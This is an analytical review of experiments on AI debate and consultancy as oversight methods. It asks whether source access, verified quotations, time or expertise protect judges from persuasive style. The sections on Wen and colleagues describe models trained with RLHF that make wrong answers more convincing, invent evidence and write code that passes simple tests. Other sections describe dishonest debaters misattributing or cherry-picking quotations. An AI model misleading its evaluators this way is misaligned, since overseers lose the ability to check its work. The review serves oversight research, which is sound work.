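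The training barely improved the model's answers, but it made the wrong ones more convincing. On questions that both versions of the model got wrong, readers accepted the wrong answer 41.0% of the time before training and 65.1% afterwards. In a second version of the experiment, with a reward based on general chatbot preferences, acceptance rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. The readers used their full three minutes in both cases, so they hadn't simply become careless.

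These increases of about 24 points do not measure the effect of presentation alone, because the content of the arguments changed along with the style. The trained model invented more plausible evidence, picked out real extracts that seemed to support the wrong answer, and contradicted itself less. Also, no opponent challenged the arguments, and no group of readers judged them without the passage. But the results do show that misleading arguments can still often persuade readers who have three minutes of access to the passage.

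In a later critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and attributed much of the result to major bugs that made the training unrealistic and easy for the model to exploit. They corrected one of the experiments and found no support for the original claims. This seriously undermines the conclusion that ordinary training makes models misleading. It matters less here, because people with the passage open did accept those arguments, however the model came to write them.

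### The experiment that is missing

No known study has varied the style of the arguments while giving judges unlimited access to the source. Liu and colleagues varied the style but did not let judges read the story. Wen and colleagues gave judges three minutes with the passage, but changed the content of the arguments along with their style.

The simplest way to fill the gap would be to repeat the detective experiment and let half the judges read the story for as long as they like. The stories are short, and even people who have read them find them hard enough that the debate would still matter.

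QuALITY would be less suitable. Bowman notes that readers with unlimited time get about 90% of its questions right. At that accuracy, an effect of the same size in log-odds as in the detective debates would be only about 3.4 percentage points instead of 8.6. A researcher who looked only at percentages might conclude that access to the source had made judges more resistant to style when it had just made them surer of the answer.

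The experiment would also need roughly 1,300 judges to have an 80% chance of detecting that access removes the presentation effect completely, judging from the uncertainty in Liu and colleagues' results. To have the same chance of detecting that access halves the effect, it would need about 5,200 judges, 14 times as many as Liu and colleagues had.

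## Can verified quotations stand in for reading the source?

Giving the judge the whole source is often impractical because it may be too long or too technical to read. The verified quotations used in hidden-passage debates are a more practical substitute. In the largest experiment of this kind, people who saw only the arguments and quotations were nearly as accurate as people who had read the whole story. No known study has tested whether quotations also make judges less responsive to style. Debaters can also mislead the judge by choosing which passages to quote.

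### What the software checks

In the debates that Khan and colleagues ran, debaters used a special marking to quote passages from the story. The software searched the story for exactly the same words, ignoring punctuation and capitalization, and showed the judge matching passages in green and the others in yellow. It didn't check passages that a debater put in ordinary quotation marks instead.

A yellow passage isn't necessarily a lie. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) describes an earlier checker from the AI company Anthropic that gave a slightly misquoted sentence the same label as an invented one.

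A green passage shows that the story contains these words in this order. The judge can't tell from it who says them, whether the speaker is lying, or what comes next. Since the software ignores punctuation, a debater could present a question as a statement. A debater could also quote only "he took the money" from "nobody believed that he took the money", and the fragment would still match.

Two of the published transcripts illustrate this. In one, the question was about a girl called Teena. The dishonest debater said that her friend Eddie taught her about isotopes on a hike, and quoted a genuine explanation by Eddie. The honest debater replied that Eddie gave this explanation later, over dinner, and quoted Teena's mother asking for it. The judge chose the right answer with 85% confidence.

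The other debate went wrong. In the story, two visitors from other planets meet in Tangier and tell each other their business. Paul is looking for a supply of meat, and the narrator is scouting for thrill-seeking tourists. The dishonest debater quoted the narrator's words and attributed them to Paul. The honest debater objected, but kept repeating Paul's line, which didn't show who was speaking. Including the narrator's question just before it, with the words "I asked him", would have shown that the man looking for meat was Paul.

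The labels also work only if the judge pays attention to them. Khan and colleagues' first AI judges trusted verified and unverified quotations equally. When the researchers relabelled one side's genuine quotations as unverified, accuracy hardly changed. After they rewrote the judge's instructions to stress the labels, accuracy was high when they relabelled quotations from the side defending the wrong answer and low when they relabelled those from the side defending the right one, although the words of the debate were the same.

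### People judging debates between AI models

The debaters in the main experiment were copies of GPT-4-Turbo, which was a leading model in late 2023 but is far behind today's. For each speech, the model wrote 16 versions, and another copy without access to the story picked the one most likely to persuade a judge. A debate lasted three rounds, with up to 150 words per speech. Consultants had up to 300, so a judge read at most 900 words from the AI models under either protocol.

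Khan and colleagues recruited 30 fluent English speakers at $35 an hour and kept 21 after a week of training and a week of trial questions. They removed people who often disagreed with the other judges or explained their verdicts poorly. They ignored accuracy when choosing whom to keep, because they wanted a method that would work when nobody knew the right answers, but they later found that agreement and accuracy ranked the judges in much the same way. The results therefore come from a selected group that was probably better at the task than the original 30.

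The 21 judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions, without learning whether they were right.

| What the judge had | People | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Question and two answers only | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |
| The whole story | at least 89% | 92.5% |

The human figures in the first and last rows aren't strictly comparable with the others, because the 60% comes from a separate batch of 24 questions and the 89% comes from the people who tested QuALITY's hard questions with no time limit. Khan and colleagues kept only questions that all of those readers had answered correctly, so the true ceiling could be anywhere from 89% to 100%. For human judges, debate therefore closed between 70% and 97% of the gap between guessing and reading, calculated as (88 − 60) / (100 − 60) with a ceiling of 100% and (88 − 60) / (89 − 60) with a ceiling of 89%. For the AI judge,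 it closed about 62%.

The researchers report more than a thousand hours of judging and 6,476 judgements, including the preliminary experiments. They don't give a time per verdict, but these totals imply an average of at least nine minutes. Reading 900 words takes about four minutes, so a typical judge had several minutes left to compare the quotations and write the required explanation.

Of the 16 judges who answered a survey, 13 said they relied mostly on quotations when deciding. This slightly eases the worry that style swayed them, but people are bad at identifying what sways them, as the judges' explanations in Liu and colleagues' detective debates suggest.

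In the experiments with AI judges, accuracy rose as debaters became more persuasive but fell as consultants became more persuasive. The rise suggests that the debaters' persuasiveness wasn't only a matter of style, which either side can use. The more persuasive debaters also used more and longer verified quotations, so part of their skill probably lay in finding evidence. Style could still have mattered, but both debaters went through the same selection for persuasiveness, so much of any advantage from style would have cancelled out.

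A preliminary experiment on length has the same problem. Some debates had speeches of 80 to 110 words, and others 300 to 350. Human accuracy in the debates with GPT-4 models stayed between 86% and 92% throughout the series. But the researchers lengthened both sides' speeches together, so the result can't show whether a long speech would beat a short one.

### Quotations with and without prose

Khan and colleagues tested what the quotations contributed by running the debates in three forms, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge: quotations only, arguments only, and both. The judge was most accurate with quotations alone, less accurate with both, and least accurate with arguments alone. The order was the same in consultancy.

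Their explanation is that free prose helps the debater defending the wrong answer more than it helps their opponent, because a debater can make false claims in prose but can't invent a verified quotation.

A simpler explanation is that quotations are evidence, and judges do better with more evidence. This would easily explain why adding quotations to arguments helped judges. It could also explain why adding arguments to quotations hurt them, if the 150-word limit applied to all three forms. A debater who wrote no arguments could then fill the whole speech with quotations, and the judge would see much more of the story.

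An experimenter could separate the two explanations by keeping the quotations fixed and adding prose. If prose helps the wrong side, accuracy should fall. The single-turn experiment by Parrish and colleagues came close to this test, and its human judges were slightly less accurate when they saw arguments as well as snippets. That result favours Khan and colleagues' explanation, but only weakly, because the judges had 90 seconds in total and reading the arguments left them less time for the passage.

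Even if prose does help the wrong side, the loss doesn't measure the presentation effect, because the experiment removed or added the prose's false claims and misleading interpretations along with its confident tone.

Khan and colleagues warn in the same paper that their findings apply only where debaters can give the judge verified evidence, and the poor result for arguments alone supports this warning. Without such evidence, the debater defending a wrong answer could invent a different story in which that answer was right. The honest debater could object, but a judge who had never seen the real story couldn't tell which debater to believe.

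Debate can still help judges without a quotation checker. In the science and technology experiment by Carro and colleagues, which hid no text from judges, debate made them more accurate, though still only a little better than chance. Judges of such debates can check the arguments against what they know about the world, whereas general knowledge is little help with the plot of an obscure science fiction story.

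### More of the story, but less accuracy

Michael and colleagues found that judges were more accurate in debates between people than in consultancies, even though the debates revealed less of the story, an average of 3.5% compared with 5.8%. If quotations were simply a partial substitute for reading, we might instead expect judges who saw more of the story to do better.

| Protocol | New quoted characters per round | Rounds | Share of story revealed | Accuracy |
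|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, human debaters | 362 | 2.7 | 3.5% | 84% |
| Consultancy, human consultant | 402 | 4.0 | 5.8% | 74% |
| Debate, GPT-4 debaters | 127 | 3.8 | about 1.7% | 78% |
| Consultancy, GPT-4 consultant | 169 | 4.2 | about 2.6% | 80% |

(The two GPT-4 shares are estimates, from multiplying the characters per round by the number of rounds and dividing by the average story length of 27,700 characters.)

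Judges of human debates saw only about 170 words of the story (fewer than 1,000 characters) and were right 84% of the time.

Michael and colleagues suggest that consultants quote more because the judge has little other reason to believe them. In a debate, a claim gains some credibility if the opponent could have refuted it but didn't, so the judge can rely on claims that no quotation directly supports. On this view, an opponent partly replaces access to the source, and may also limit how much a debater gains from fluent but false prose.

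But the comparison doesn't show that extra quotations made judges less accurate. Judges decided when to stop, and an undecided judge would ask for another round and see more quotations from the story. Difficult cases would then have both more quotations and more errors. A fairer test would fix the number of rounds and vary how much the debaters could quote.

In these experiments, the screen gave judges some context by listing the quotations beside the transcript in the order they appeared in the story. A judge could see, for example, that a threat came after the crime it supposedly explained, even if a debater had quoted the threat first. But the list didn't show the parts of the story between the quotations.

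### Choosing what to quote

Selective quotation is partly a matter of presentation. A debater can change how strong a case looks by choosing which true sentences to show and where to cut them, without changing which answer is right. Unlike jargon, selective quotation also changes the evidence the judge sees, so a judge misled by the extracts may still be reasoning well from them.

This makes selective quotation harder to resist than ornate language. We can tell a judge to ignore jargon, but a judge can't take account of an unquoted sentence unless somebody who has read the story points it out.

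Verified quotations can still mislead a judge when they leave out key evidence, as the errors in consultancy show. Khan and colleagues found that in 74% of wrong consultancy verdicts, the judge had failed to get key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer. These consultants often gave plausible quotations and avoided the ones that would have exposed them. Michael and colleagues attributed 52% of the errors with human consultants to the same cause.

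Judges can sometimes expose an unsupported claim by questioning the consultant. One consultant argued that a man called Conners was angry because a senator had told him off. Its genuine quotations mentioned a senator's secretary, which made the claim sound well supported. The judge asked for a passage that mentioned a senator, then asked whether the story contained a confrontation with one. The consultant admitted that it was inferring the confrontation, and the judge chose the other answer.

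In a debate, one side can quote a sentence the other left out, but has to find it first. Khan and colleagues' error analysis appears to cover 57 wrong debate verdicts, judging by its percentages, and a verdict could have more than one cause. In 38 of them (67%), the honest debater chose quotations badly, often overlooking one that would have settled the question. In 15 (26%), the honest debater didn't answer the opponent's arguments properly. In 14 (25%), the judge misread the debate or missed key evidence. The analysis had no category for style or rhetoric, so it doesn't show how often either contributed.

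Another 15 errors involved right answers that were hard to prove with quotations, because some facts are spread across a whole story and others depend on what it leaves out. A wrong answer with one vivid sentence in its favour may then look better supported. In one consultancy, the wrong answer was that a government agency prevented crime with brain implants. The consultant was defending the right answer and could quote a list of the agency's other methods, but no extract could prove that the story never mentioned implants. The AI judge asking the questions kept demanding conclusive evidence, but the human judge who gave the verdict got it right.

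A judge who suspects selective quotation may also need a way to say so. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), a study of AI fact-checkers, treats a claim as cherry-picked if it is literally true but omits context that would change the impression it gives. The fact-checkers could return a verdict of conflicting evidence, but did so too rarely. Khan and colleagues' human judges had no such option, since they had to favour one answer and couldn't enter a confidence of 50%.

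### When the sources themselves disagree

In a debate about a story, the story is the final authority. But in most real disputes, sources contradict one another, so a debater can quote accurately from a source that is wrong.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 after reading arguments by GPT-4o models, which cited web pages. The researchers deliberately gave the models both factual sources and misinformation, so a model defending a false claim had real pages to cite. A quotation checker could confirm that such a page existed and that the model had reported its contents accurately, but not that those contents were true.

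Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a consultancy. This comparison somewhat overstates debate's advantage, because the researchers picked the debate judges from the consultancy judges, favouring those who had given thoughtful responses. Both protocols used citations, so the experiment also can't show what the citations contributed. According to two AI models that classified the debaters' methods of persuasion, the debaters mostly pointed to conflicting evidence and rarely appealed to emotion. But the researchers didn't vary these methods, so we don't know how much any of them swayed the judges.

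Even irrelevant citations can persuade people. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), people read chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations. They trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random. Those who checked the citations trusted the answers less, although people who were already suspicious may have been more likely to check. The experiment measured trust in a single answer, so the effect might be smaller in a debate, where an opponent can point out that a citation is irrelevant.

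AI judges can make a similar mistake with genuine extracts. *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) tested four AI judges on the values that an AI agent enters when it uses a software tool. The researchers took 59 wrong values and added extracts from the agent's earlier history in which the same values appeared. The extracts showed only that the values had come up before, but every judge's average score for the wrong values rose, by between 14 and 39 points. Three judges then each accepted between 28 and 49 of the 59 wrong values, while the fourth accepted only two.

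None of these experiments varied the style of a debate while giving judges quotations or links they could check. Liu and colleagues' design would suit such a test. An experimenter could add a few genuine but irrelevant quotations, highlighted in green, to the correct side's speeches in half the debates and to the wrong side's in the other half. If judges moved towards whichever side had the green text, this would show that the presentation of verified quotations can sway judges even when their content is irrelevant.

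## Does more time make a judge less dependent on presentation?

Judges need time to check the context of a quotation or work out whether a long speech makes one point or three, and most of the judges described so far had only a few minutes. With less time, a judge might rely more on length and tone and less on the argument. No known debate experiment has tested this by varying style and time together. Researchers have varied time limits and recorded how long judges took, but they measured accuracy rather than the effect of presentation.

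"Time" also covers three different things, and each could affect style in its own way.

A judge with more time can reread a speech, work out what the jargon means and notice when two reasons are really the same. But more time can also expose the judge to more stylistic features, since a technical phrase in the last line only affects someone who reads that far. Under a fixed time limit, padding in one side's speech also leaves the judge less time to read the other's. At 240 words a minute, 80 extra words take up 20 seconds.

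A judge who has more time to search the source can answer the question without relying on the debaters. The debaters' style would then matter less, but only because their arguments would matter less too.

Further rounds give the opponent a chance to expose empty phrases, but they also add speeches with a style of their own.

### Sixty, ninety and 120 seconds

The most direct evidence on time limits comes from the pilot rounds of the single-turn experiment, in which judges could open the passage. Parrish and colleagues first set a limit of 60 seconds. Several judges who saw arguments felt they didn't have enough time to read them, so in the second round the researchers allowed 90 seconds for half of the questions. In the third, they allowed 90 seconds for half and 120 for the rest.

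Accuracy hardly changed with longer time limits, and judges were slightly less accurate with 120 seconds than with 90. Longer limits helped most when judges had only the passage, with no snippets or arguments. Those judges may have spent the extra seconds looking for the relevant page, which the snippets would have shown them. The researchers concluded that a lack of time to read the arguments probably wasn't what held accuracy down.

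No round included both the 60-second and the 120-second limit, which weakens the comparison. Between rounds, the judges gained practice and the writers learned which of their arguments had won. In the main experiment, workers' accuracy rose by about four percentage points between their first ten tasks and their last ten, so practice alone could hide a small effect of the time limit or be mistaken for one.

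In the main experiment, judges had 90 seconds, and most answered before time ran out. The median was 69 seconds for judges with only the passage and under a minute for the others. Judges who took longer on average were no more accurate. More time may still help, since some judges may take longer because they read carefully and others because they read slowly, and the two would cancel out in a correlation.

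The pay gave workers a reason to hurry. They earned 15 cents per question and another 40 cents if they were right. The researchers calculated that someone who was right 65% of the time and took 90 seconds per question would earn $16.40 an hour. At that rate, spending an extra 30 seconds on a question costs a worker about 14 cents, which they earn back only if it raises their chance of being right by at least 34 percentage points. A worker who wanted to earn more would therefore have left most of any extra time unused, as long as there were more questions to answer.

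### How long judges take without a tight limit

The pilot of the two-turn experiment gives a better idea of how much time people want. Parrish and colleagues asked each judge for three verdicts on a question, the first two without the passage and without any time limit. These are the response times of the 16 most accurate judges, who went on to the main experiment:

| Verdict | What was new | Limit | First quartile | Median | Third quartile |
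|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Snippets, with or without arguments | None | 49 s | 73 s | 101 s |
| Second | The replies to them | None | 35 s | 56 s | 82 s |
| Third | The passage | 5 minutes | 54 s | 117 s | 195 s |

A typical judge thus spent 73 seconds on the opening material and about two more minutes with the passage. Adding the two medians gives 190 seconds, about twice the 90 seconds that judges in the single-turn experiment had for both. This total is approximate, because medians don't add exactly. Some of these judges also saw no arguments, so reading two full arguments probably took longer than 73 seconds. The 60, 90 and 120 seconds allowed in the earlier pilots are all short by this standard. The pilots therefore compared three groups of hurried judges, and they give little evidence about what an unhurried judge would do.

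The five-minute limit was much looser. Judges gave at least three quarters of their third verdicts with more than 100 seconds left. The researchers kept this limit for each verdict in the main experiment, and arguments and counter-arguments still did not improve accuracy. Lack of time is therefore probably not the whole reason debate didn't help judges who could read the passage.

People also seem to rely on presentation when nobody is rushing them. The judges in the two-turn pilot who favoured the more detailed answers had no deadline for their first two verdicts, so if they used this rule there, time pressure can't have been the cause. Liu and colleagues excluded very fast readers from their analysis of the detective debates, so everyone in it must have spent at least a minute and a half reading, yet the manipulations still changed verdicts. Careless clicking therefore can't explain the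 effect, though it could still be larger under time pressure or smaller among people who read everything twice.

Comparing slow readers with fast ones in such data wouldn't settle the question either, because people choose their own pace. Someone who finds a debate confusing may read it slowly and also side with whichever debater sounds more expert.

Judges can also use extra time to discuss a debate with each other. In one part of the experiment by Carro and colleagues, groups of two to four people read a debate on a scientific or technical subject, gave their verdicts, and then discussed it for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator. Accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, consistent with 80 and 79 correct verdicts out of 127. The discussion therefore made almost no difference overall. The researchers didn't vary the style of the debates, and a group can spread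 one member's first impression as easily as correct it. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that people correct a poor verdict just by spending longer on the same arguments.

### When more effort came with more mistakes

Time limits were also central to the experiment in which Wen and colleagues gave readers a QuALITY passage and an AI model's argument for one answer. The researchers reported overall error rates as well as the acceptance of wrong answers. In a second task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could write and run their own tests. The models had about seven billion parameters each, which is very small by today's standards.

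| Task and source of reward in training | Time limit | Errors before training | Errors after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, imitation of human judges | 3 minutes | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 3 minutes | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 10 minutes | 31.3% | 45.7% |

In the first row, readers did worse than a coin toss even with the passage in front of them. They used all three minutes, so the time limit did constrain them, unlike in the single-turn experiment. More time would probably have corrected many of the errors, since QuALITY's answer key comes from people who read without a time limit. But everyone had the same three minutes, so the experiment can't show whether six minutes would have made the persuasive arguments less persuasive.

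In the programming task, the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the other version's (an average of 558 seconds, compared with 540), and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety. But nine of the ten students made more errors when judging the trained model's programs. On problems that both versions got wrong, the students accepted 47.9% of the trained model's programs, compared with 29.6% of the other version's.

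The reason seems to be partly how the programs looked. After training, the incorrect programs were less often divided into small named functions, and their logic was more tangled. The students found them hard to follow and relied on tests instead. But training had rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, and the students' own tests were mostly simple too. One program passed all four tests a student had written, and the student was certain it was right, but it passed only 26.8% of the official tests.

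Code structure isn't a clean example of presentation, because the training changed what the programs did as well as how they looked. The case still shows that extra time helps only if the judge uses it for a check that can expose the fault. A debate judge who rereads a fluent speech may gain as little as a student who writes another easy test.

### A training judge that never checked the story

A later critique by Chandna and colleagues changed the interpretation of these results. They found that the code cut the stories to about 480 tokens during training, roughly a tenth of their average length. They estimated that this left the model without enough information to find the right answer in 86% to 88% of cases. The program that scored the model's arguments was given none of the story, so it couldn't check whether they were correct. Training could therefore improve only how convincing the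 model sounded.

When the researchers restored the full stories for both the model and its scorer, switched to a newer model and let it reason in writing, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. With the newer model but without the full stories, accuracy stayed close to chance. Access to the story therefore mattered a great deal, but we can't tell whether it mattered more for the model or for its scorer, because the researchers restored it for both at once. They tested only the version with general chatbot preferences and didn't repeat the experiment with people.

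The critics are more cautious about the programming task. The experiment's code truncated about a third of the problem descriptions and capped the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. But in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong, they write that they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect.

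In the same post, the original team replies that they deliberately withheld the story from one of the scoring programs to imitate people who don't have time to check a long article against every answer. The critics respond that the original paper never mentioned this choice, and that earlier human judges without the story had other help, such as verified quotations or an opponent.

Whoever is right about the intention, the reply suggests another way time could matter. A scorer that never reads the story is like a judge with no time to look anything up. Training a model against such a judge rewards it for sounding right. The judge's lack of time would then affect the arguments themselves, and a later judge with plenty of time would face more polished misinformation. This is an inference from one flawed training run, but it would be worth testing in debate, where an opponent might counteract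 the effect.

### Ending the debate too early

Extra rounds differ from extra minutes because the debaters do part of the checking. In the hidden-passage debates of Michael and colleagues, the judge chose when to stop. Of about 24 wrong verdicts, the judge stopped after a single round in six (25%) and immediately after switching to the other answer in another two (8%).

Both habits favour presentation, at least in principle. A judge who stops after one round has heard two prepared cases and no replies, and one who stops right after switching hasn't heard anyone attack the argument that changed their mind. The judge of the Russian spy debate would have given the wrong verdict if they had stopped after the openings.

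But the error counts don't include the debates that ended after one round with a correct verdict. If a quarter of all debates ended that quickly, we should expect a quarter of the errors to come from them, and stopping early did no extra harm. Judges also tend to stop early when a case looks easy, so even a full count wouldn't show what another round would have done. The published categories can overlap, and they don't show how many of the eight hasty verdicts also involved rhetoric or style.

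The formal penalty for continuing was small. A judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. For a judge who is 90% sure, and right 90% of the time in such cases, the expected score is

0.9 × log₂(0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1) = −0.47.

A judge whose 92% confidence is well founded can expect a score of −0.40, which is 0.07 higher than at 90%. A round that raises well-founded confidence by those two points therefore gains the judge more than the penalty for the round takes away. The judges were paid by the hour, whatever their score, so they had no financial reason to rush. The researchers suspect that they had underestimated the effort of judging another round, which is itself a reason to stop.

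On average, another round seems to have been worthwhile if there was an opponent. Judges of human debates gained 0.09 bits of information per round, nearly twice the penalty, while judges of human consultancies gained only 0.01. (A bit here is one point on the scoring scale, or the gain from moving from 50% to 100% on the right answer.) These are averages over all rounds, and the last ones may have been worth less. Even so, the contrast suggests that hearing more from a single adviser helps a judge much less than hearing an opponent respond.

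Michael and colleagues propose requiring the judge to wait at least one more round after the opening and after any change of mind. They could also have increased the reward for being right. In early pilots, they let the debaters decide when to end the debate, but debates often ended too soon because the honest debater overestimated how strong the case already looked.

Longer debates have their own problems. After the openings, the two sides spoke in a fixed order within each round, so the second debater always had the last word, however many rounds there were. Barnes and Christiano also encountered obfuscated arguments in debates about physics puzzles. A dishonest debater can build an argument with so many steps that neither side can say which one is wrong, and more rounds may only add more steps. Michael and colleagues saw little of this in debates about short stories, where a quotation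 can often settle the point.

Carro and colleagues tested something close to extra rounds in another part of their experiment. After reading the debate and giving a verdict, each person discussed it with two AI models, one assigned to each answer, in three turns of up to 50 words. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%. That is three more correct verdicts among 105 people, which could easily be chance. These judges had already read three rounds of debate, so there may have been little left to reveal.

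### One debate under two time limits

A direct test would give judges different amounts of time to read the same speeches from the detective debates. An ordinary reader needs about three minutes to read one debate. Half the judges could have two minutes, enough to skim everything, and the other half ten, enough to read the debate twice and compare the two sides. If more time makes judges less dependent on presentation, the shift towards the manipulated side should be smaller in the ten-minute group.

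Judges given the long limit might not use all of it. Workers in the single-turn experiment left much of their 90 seconds unused, and a flat fee would encourage judges to finish early here too. To discourage this, the researchers could keep the speeches on screen for a minimum time or pay more for a correct verdict. They could also ask some of the judges with the long limit to rate each side's evidence, logic and replies before choosing, as Liu and colleagues suggest. Comparing these judges with the rest of the group would separate the effect of having time from the effect of using it well. With two equal groups, the sample would have to be about as large as for the test of source access.

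Testing the effect of further rounds requires new rebuttals as well as new judges. Some judges would give a verdict after reading the manipulated speech, and others after also reading the opponent's rebuttal. That rebuttal would have to respond directly to the jargon or padding, unlike the rebuttals in the detective debates, which were left unchanged.

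## Does knowing the subject protect a judge?

A judge who knows the subject might see straight away that an impressive phrase means nothing. The debate experiments give little sign that expertise protects judges in this way, but they test it poorly, because no known experiment has asked real experts to judge debates in which researchers manipulated one side's style. Outside debate, psychologists have compared experts with lay people more directly and found that expertise protected against some kinds of empty decoration.

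Expertise can mean several things. A cardiologist judging a debate about a heart drug knows facts that neither debater can explain away. An experienced debate judge may know no medicine but may notice that one side never answered the main objection. Someone who has read about persuasion may recognise padding or a false choice. All three also have prior beliefs, which can be wrong even when they feel like knowledge.

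### Experience that did not help in the detective debates

Liu and colleagues asked their judges to rate themselves on four seven-point scales covering debating experience and familiarity with detective stories and with the relevant bias. They then checked whether judges with higher ratings gave more accurate verdicts or followed the bias less.

The check on bias-following gives a direct estimate of how much a judge's experience changes the effect of presentation, which most debate experiments can't provide. If experienced judges follow the manipulated side less often, presentation sways them less.

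None of the four ratings was consistently associated with protection. For familiarity with the specific bias, the odds ratio was 1.00 (95% interval 0.87 to 1.14), so the estimated odds of choosing the manipulated side did not change with each extra point on the scale. That interval is for a one-point difference. Over the six steps from the bottom of the scale to the top, its limits compound to 0.87⁶ ≈ 0.43 and 1.14⁶ ≈ 2.2. If judges at the bottom followed the manipulated side 59% of the time, those at the top could follow it anywhere from 38% to 76% of the time. The data therefore don't rule out substantial protection or substantial harm.

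Judges with moderate experience of judging debates seemed to follow the manipulation more often than judges with little or extensive experience (p = .077). This would fit the worry that people who know a subject only partly are the easiest to impress, but the evidence is too weak to rely on.

Most surprisingly, judges who said they knew detective fiction well were right 42% of the time, compared with 58% for those who said they knew it little (p = .048). However, four ratings and two outcomes make at least eight tests. Eight independent tests would produce at least one p-value below .05 about a third of the time (1 − 0.95⁸), even if no real relationship existed.

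Even if the result is real, knowing a genre isn't the same as knowing the case. A keen mystery reader knows that alibis matter, but in these debates a judge could learn only from the debaters whether a particular suspect had one. Genre knowledge might even mislead judges, for example by encouraging them to expect a twist. Of the 242 judges whose explanations the researchers coded, 46 looked for clues that weren't in the story, but this habit showed no clear link with accuracy, so it may not explain the result.

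These correlations can't show that expertise fails to protect judges. People rate their own experience inaccurately, and someone who has judged a few school debates may choose the same rating as a professional. Experience may also be correlated with something else that affects their judgments, such as education. Researchers could test this better by giving a randomly chosen half of the judges a short lesson on forensic terms before they read the jargon debates, then checking whether the jargon swayed those judges less than the rest.

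### Judges who noticed the manipulation

After the verdict, Liu and colleagues asked judges how noticeable any biased debating had been, and those who had noticed some then said which side seemed more biased. Of the 297 judges of manipulated debates, 88 (30%) correctly named the manipulated side. They had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges (p = .014).

This looks like good evidence that spotting a trick protects against it. But "everyone else" includes two very different groups, which the published totals allow us to separate:

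| What the judge reported after the verdict | Judges | Had chosen the manipulated side |
|---|---|---|
| No bias | 133 | 53% |
| Bias, and named the manipulated side | 88 | 48% |
| Bias, but did not name the manipulated side | 76 | 80% |

Judges who noticed nothing followed the manipulation only slightly more often than those who spotted it, and the difference could be due to chance. The 63% figure is high mainly because of the 76 judges in the bottom row, who blamed the other side, both sides or neither, or weren't sure.

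A likely explanation is that people tend to call the side they have just rejected biased. A judge who voted against the manipulated side would then call it biased and be counted as having spotted the manipulation. A judge who voted for it would call its opponent biased and be counted in the bottom row. The researchers reasonably asked about bias only after the verdict, because asking earlier would have alerted the judges. As a result, we can't tell whether noticing the manipulation changed the verdict or the verdict changed which side judges called biased.

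Judges were also poor at telling whether a debate had been manipulated. They reported bias in 55% of the manipulated debates and 49% of the plain ones. Only 33 judges correctly named both the side and the kind of manipulation. They identified extra length most often, with 15 of 72 judges answering correctly, compared with six of about 75 each for anchoring, fallacies and jargon.

Judges who spotted the manipulated side were about as accurate as the rest (52.3% compared with 51.2%). The manipulation was balanced between the two sides, so a judge who distrusts padding avoids a mistake when the dishonest debater pads and makes one when the honest debater does. Recognising a trick can stop it from swaying a judge, but it would help the judge tell who is right only if dishonest debaters used such tricks more often than honest ones.

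### Some judges are better than others

In the human debates that Michael and colleagues ran, the two best judges were right in all 36 debates they judged between them. Every judge in the top half was right at least 90% of the time, while the average over all debates was 84%.

Picking out the best records afterwards exaggerates such differences. If every judge had an 84% chance of being right each time, a judge of 18 debates would have about a 4% chance of a perfect record (0.84¹⁸ ≈ 0.04). Two such records among at most 19 judges suggest that some judges were better than others, but luck probably helped.

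It is also unclear what these judges were good at. They couldn't know the subject, because the stories were obscure fiction. They may have read more carefully, or learned from the feedback after each debate how their fellow students argued. For example, they usually turned against a debater caught in an obvious lie, though nobody had told them to punish lies heavily. This habit helps only if debaters assigned the correct answer tell the truth, and at least one of them lied on purpose in the hope of winning.

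The researchers didn't manipulate style, so a perfect record doesn't show that a judge can resist it. Style may have helped the two best judges reach some of their correct verdicts.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning ability directly instead of inferring it from results. In their first study, 192 people each answered four questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, after questioning an AI model about them. Accuracy was weakly correlated with scores on tests of numeracy (r = 0.25) and formal logic (r = 0.15), but not with scores on two other reasoning tests. A correlation of 0.25 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in accuracy between people. But four questions are a very rough measure of someone's accuracy, which would make any real relationship look weaker. As in the student debates, the researchers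 didn't vary style, so the correlations don't show whether people who reason better are less influenced by it.

### General beliefs about COVID-19

Judges rarely have strong opinions about a fictional story before they judge it. To study judges with strong prior opinions, Rahman and colleagues screened 650 people and chose 34 with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 with sceptical ones. The judges gave a verdict on each specific claim before and after the debate or consultancy.

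| Judge's general view | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

The two groups started at almost the same accuracy, so agreeing with scientists in general helped little in judging particular claims. For example, someone who believes masks work may reject the true claim that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical ones. Both groups then gained seven percentage points from debate.

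Consultancy affected mainstream and sceptical judges differently. When the judge began with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, judges with mainstream views kept the right answer in only 30 of 76 sessions (39.5%), while sceptical judges kept it in 39 of 64 (60.9%). Sceptics may be warier of an AI adviser, or the mainstream judges may have trusted an adviser who cited sources. In either case, holding the better-supported general view did not protect judges from a persuasive adviser.

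Having an opposing debater helped judges much more. Mainstream judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies.

Confident mistakes were harder to correct. Debate changed the minds of 61.5% of the judges who started out wrong and were less than 40% sure, but only 33.3% of those who were at least 70% sure. The researchers tested the difference between debate and consultancy but did not test this one, so it is only suggestive.

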